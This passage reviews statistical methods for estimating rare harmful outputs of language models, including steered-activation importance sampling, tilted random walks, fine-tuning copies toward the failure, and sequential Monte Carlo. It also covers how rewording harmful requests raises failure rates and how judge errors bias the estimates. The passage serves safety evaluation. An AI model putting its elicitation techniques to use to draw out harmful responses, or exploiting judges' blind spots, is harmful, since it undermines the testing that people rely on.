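*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates $h$ for one wording at a time. The study starts with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any tricks for getting around a model's refusals. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

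| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few responses, but to more requests when each had over 1,000.

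Ten thousand responses per request is too many for routine use, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling. Their proposal is the same model with its internal activations shifted in the direction that separates examples of the bad behaviour from examples without it. A stronger shift makes failures more common but also makes the weights more uneven. The weight of a response $y$ to wording $x'$ is a product over its tokens:

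$$w(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

where $p$ is the original model, $q$ the proposal and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$. Small differences at each token can multiply into an enormous weight over a long response.

Two further settings limit how large the weight can get. The proposal can take a share $\alpha$ of each token's probability from the original model, so that no single ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$. It can also return to the original model after the first $s$ tokens, after which every ratio is 1. Together they keep the weight at or below $\alpha^{-s}$, which is 1,024 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 10. All three settings were chosen with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, and the same proposal was then used for the rest.

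With 1,000 responses per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. According to the paper, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can, for example, estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 responses.

That is also about the lowest probability the test can verify. At a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 direct responses contain one failure on average, and a single failure is consistent with any rate from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The comparison left out requests with no failures among the direct samples, so a request with a true rate of 0.00001 has only about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

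A second test covered flattery and invented facts, with 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

### How much rewording changed the estimates

Angell and colleagues then had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests (it refused to reword the other four). The rewordings were meant to resemble different users asking for the same thing, not to fool the model. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimate was 0.0000009 for the original and 0.19 for the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful response, the average over all 25 would be 0.0076, about 8,000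 times the estimate for the original.

The original is a single wording and the worst is the highest of 25, so some of this gap would appear even if the original were a typical member of the group. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also tends to pick one that is too high. But direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings really were worse. For 100 of the requests, the table shows how many got at least one harmful response in 100 tries:

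| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

It is less certain that the rewordings all ask for the same thing. The paper calls them "generally semantically equivalent" and prints examples, but reports no human study. In one example, a customer wants to dispute a card payment to "trick" a shop into a refund. The rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help to "proceed legally". A model that helps with the second request hasn't failed in the same way. If 5% of rewordings changed the request like this, 72% of the sets of 25 would contain at least one, and the easier request would often be the "worst" rewording.

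In the last experiment, Angell and colleagues forecast the highest $h$ among new wordings. If a share $F(\tau)$ of wordings has an $h$ of at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new wordings has an $h$ above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The researchers put 30% of their 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and found that forecasts from this set predicted the other 70% well. The random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so this result is little evidence that the method works for entirely new requests. The forecast probability is also zero for any $\tau$ above the highest $h$ in the evaluation set, so it can't estimate the risk from wordings worse than any the tester has seen.

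### Tilted distributions

Shifting activations requires access to the model's internals. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead borrow a method from statistical physics that leaves the model as it is. They give every response a score $\phi(y)$ and sample from a tilted distribution:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

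With $\lambda = -0.7$, each extra point of score roughly doubles a response's probability relative to the others. The constant $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To sample from this distribution, each step of a random walk cuts the current response at a random token and generates a new ending. If the original model generates the ending and all responses have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel out of the Metropolis-Hastings rule, so the walk accepts the new response $y'$ with probability $\min\{1, e^{-\lambda(\phi(y')-\phi(y))}\}$. Several walks with different values of $\lambda$ cover the range from ordinary responses to extreme ones. The samples from all the walks together determine the unknown values of $Z$ through a set of simultaneous equations.

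Dorman and colleagues applied this to TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often its stories are very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula, and how often the model produces text to which it assigns an unusually high or low probability. The model is small enough for them to draw millions of direct samples, but these can't confirm estimates for events too rare to appear among them.

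*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the approach on events with known probabilities and found no successes when the probability was below about one in 100,000. The paper attributes this to the small steps of the random walk, which make it hard to reach an isolated group of failing responses. Like splitting, the method needs a graded score.

### Changing the weights

Iterative unalignment, the method that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* proposes, builds its proposal by training a copy of the model until the event becomes common. If the proposal produces the event with probability $r$, the squared relative error from $N$ responses is

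$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways in which the event can happen. With $r = 0.5$ and perfectly even amplification, 128 responses give a relative error of 9%. With a $\chi^2$ of 20, the error is 57%.

The method trains a copy of the model to increase a surrogate, a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters and tends to rise with the probability of the event. Training on the event itself would fail because the first batches contain no examples of it. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and the program strengthens this penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven. As with any proposal distribution, those weights can't reveal failures that the batch missed.

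Most of the tests measured how often a response contains a particular token, which makes accurate reference values possible. At each step of an ordinary response, the model already computes the probability that the target token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of how often responses contain it, and even responses without the token contribute to the estimate.

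The paper tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation for training. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 responses were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

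These events are much rarer than those in the tests by Angell and colleagues, but also much simpler than harmful behaviour. The log-probability of a token is an obvious surrogate for whether the token appears. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the paper suggests using a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, as the surrogate. In preliminary experiments, errors grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

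### Copying promising beginnings

A language model generates a response one token at a time, so a program can also intervene before the response is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel. At intervals, it copies the promising ones, drops others, and adjusts the weights of those it keeps to compensate.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a learned "twist" function to estimate which beginnings of responses are likely to lead to the event. Ideally, the beginnings at each stage would have the same distribution as the beginnings of responses that end in the event. Learning the function requires examples of the event, which are scarce when the event is rare.

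Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 multilevel version, by four of the same researchers, among the methods that build a proposal. The levels can ease the shortage of examples for the same reason as in multilevel splitting. But the tests of weighted ensembles compare against the 2024 version, so they don't show how much the levels help.

Weighted ensembles, the method of Liu and colleagues, do not need the learned function. Suppose a program has 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and sorts them into two groups: two that look likely to end in failure and 98 that look ordinary. The program resamples each group to 50 members and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each member of the first group now has a weight of $0.02/50 = 0.0004$. If five of them end in failure and no members of the other group do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. The estimate is unbiased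 however the program forms the groups, but poor groups increase its variance. The best results came from grouping by the model's activations early in the response and by the judge's score later.

One test estimated how often a slightly larger TinyStories model writes a toxic ending to a particular story. The true probability, estimated from a million direct samples, was 0.0000124. Each run of the test used 14,336 responses. Over 40 runs, the best weighted ensemble's estimates averaged 0.0000129, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 0.0000200, or about 160% of the true value. Direct sampling with the same number of responses would have had a standard deviation of about 240% of the true value, so it would have needed 2.2 times as many samples to match the ensemble's precision. By the same calculation, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues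 did worse than direct sampling in this test.

The second test used three harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. The true rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The weighted ensemble's estimates varied between runs by roughly 20%, 20% and 27% of those rates, compared with 19%, 16% and 62% for direct sampling. The method therefore reduced the number of samples needed only for the rarest request, though five runs per request are too few for a precise comparison.

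### Covering a distribution of rewordings

All five methods estimate $h$ for a fixed prompt. The easiest way to extend them to rewordings is to draw a new wording from $D$ for each response and leave the rest unchanged. With importance sampling, the probability of the wording cancels out of the weight, so the estimate of the total rate is still unbiased.

But this reduces only $W$. In the example with one bad wording, even a perfect method that removed $W$ entirely would leave $B$, which is a tenth of the original variance, so the variance can fall by at most a factor of ten. The reduction would probably be much smaller, because nearly all of $W$ comes from the bad wording, which fails so often that direct sampling easily measures its failure rate.

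Estimating $h$ precisely for each wording can waste responses. In a larger space with the same proportion of bad wordings, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 98,000 wordings, even if the tester knows every $h$ exactly. At 500 responses per wording, that is 49 million responses, whereas direct sampling with a new wording each time needs only 990,000. The full 10- to 20-fold saving carries over only if all wordings fail at about the same low rate, and the experiment with Grok-3 suggests that they don't.

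To reduce $B$, the tester has to draw bad wordings more often. With a proposal distribution $Q$ over wordings, the weight becomes

$$\frac{D(x')}{Q(x')} \times \frac{p(y \mid x')}{q(y \mid x')}$$

If $Q$ picked the bad wording half the time, about 21,000 responses from the unmodified model would give a relative error of 10%. But the tester must first find that wording. With only 1,000 rewordings, sampling 29 responses to each would have a 95% chance of revealing it. With 52 million, the tester needs a search method, such as the gradient methods that Wu and Hilton used for random inputs. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their own estimates with such methods.

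Each method would need its own changes:

| Method | What guides it to failures | Change needed to cover rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Steered activations | Examples of the behaviour | Add a proposal distribution over wordings |
| Tilted distributions | A graded score | Let the random walk change the prompt too |
| Iterative unalignment | A surrogate for the event | Train one altered model on many wordings |
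| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | A learned function | Train the function on many wordings |
| Weighted ensembles | Activations and the judge's score | Start the partial responses from different wordings |

The random walk is easy to adapt, since it can swap a word in the prompt, keep the response, and use the model to compute how much more or less probable that response has become. An altered model trained on many wordings might make failures common on some wordings but not others, which would again produce huge weights.

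Weighted ensembles and twisted sequential Monte Carlo have a different limit if they draw wordings only at the start. In that case, 1,000 partial responses contain at most 1,000 wordings, and copying the promising responses never adds a new wording. The variance therefore can't fall below $B/1{,}000$, however well the copying works.

RARETRAP, the splitting tool described earlier, already searches over prompts. Eshra and colleagues define the failure probability separately from the method that estimates it, so other estimators could replace theirs. Lucky responses from random decoding would still be a problem. One untested remedy is to make each particle a pair consisting of a wording and a response. Some moves would change a word of the prompt and others would rewrite the end of the response, so particles could move closer to failure through either kind of change.

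Token events would be a good first test for such combinations. The reference calculation from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* works for any prompt, so researchers could compute $h$ accurately for each of 1,000 rewordings and compare each method's estimate with the average of those values.

### Errors of the automatic judge

Apart from the token events, these tests rely on a program to decide which responses count as failures. Suppose the judge misses a share $a$ of the real failures and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the harmless responses. The rate that every method estimates is then

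$$q = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If the true failure rate $p$ is 0.0001, the miss rate $a$ is 10% and the false-alarm rate $b$ is 0.1%, then the measured rate $q$ is about 0.0011. Missed failures lower the estimate by a tenth of the true rate, but false alarms raise it by about ten times the true rate. A more efficient sampler needs fewer responses to estimate $q$, but it doesn't correct this error.

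The results for Olmo-3-7B give a rough idea of how large $b$ can be. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, independently of the request, 63% of requests would have had at least one flagged response among 10,000. Only 17.9% did, so a false-alarm rate that was the same for every request would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. That limit is reassuring for estimates near 1 in 10,000, but it is too high to support estimates of 1 in a million. False alarms could also cluster on a few requests, or be more common for models with a different style of refusal.

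Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful responses that a judge can't detect. If the judge misses a whole category of failures, $a$ can be close to 1, and the estimate then has no useful relation to the true rate. The judge also affects their choice of proposal, because the cross-entropy method favours settings that produce flagged responses. If responses that the judge wrongly flags are easier to produce than real failures, the proposal may end up producing mostly those.

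Checking the flagged responses by hand is less reliable when a few of them have most of the weight. In the weighted-ensemble test on the rarest harmful request, a run produced about six flagged responses out of 1,024. Their weights were so uneven that they provided only as much information as 1.6 equally weighted responses. Reading six responses takes a few minutes, but one wrong verdict could remove most of the estimate.

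Choosing the judge's threshold is a separate problem from the judge's mistakes. In another toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, lowering the threshold on the judge's score from 5 to 3 raised the true probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. They estimated the new rate by reusing the responses sampled for the first threshold. Estimates from the weighted ensembles that grouped by activations were within about 2% of the true rate, but those from the two methods that used proposals were about 60% too low, because these methods had concentrated on responses above the old threshold. A tester who expects to switch to a stricter judge should therefore prefer a method that keeps sampling ordinary responses, or plan to run the test again.

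Rewording a request can also cause judging errors. The StrongREJECT judge takes the user's request as input along with the response, so a new wording can change its verdict even if the response is the same. This would increase $B$ and make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is. An experimenter can avoid the problem by giving the judge the original request every time, provided that the rewordings ask for the same thing.
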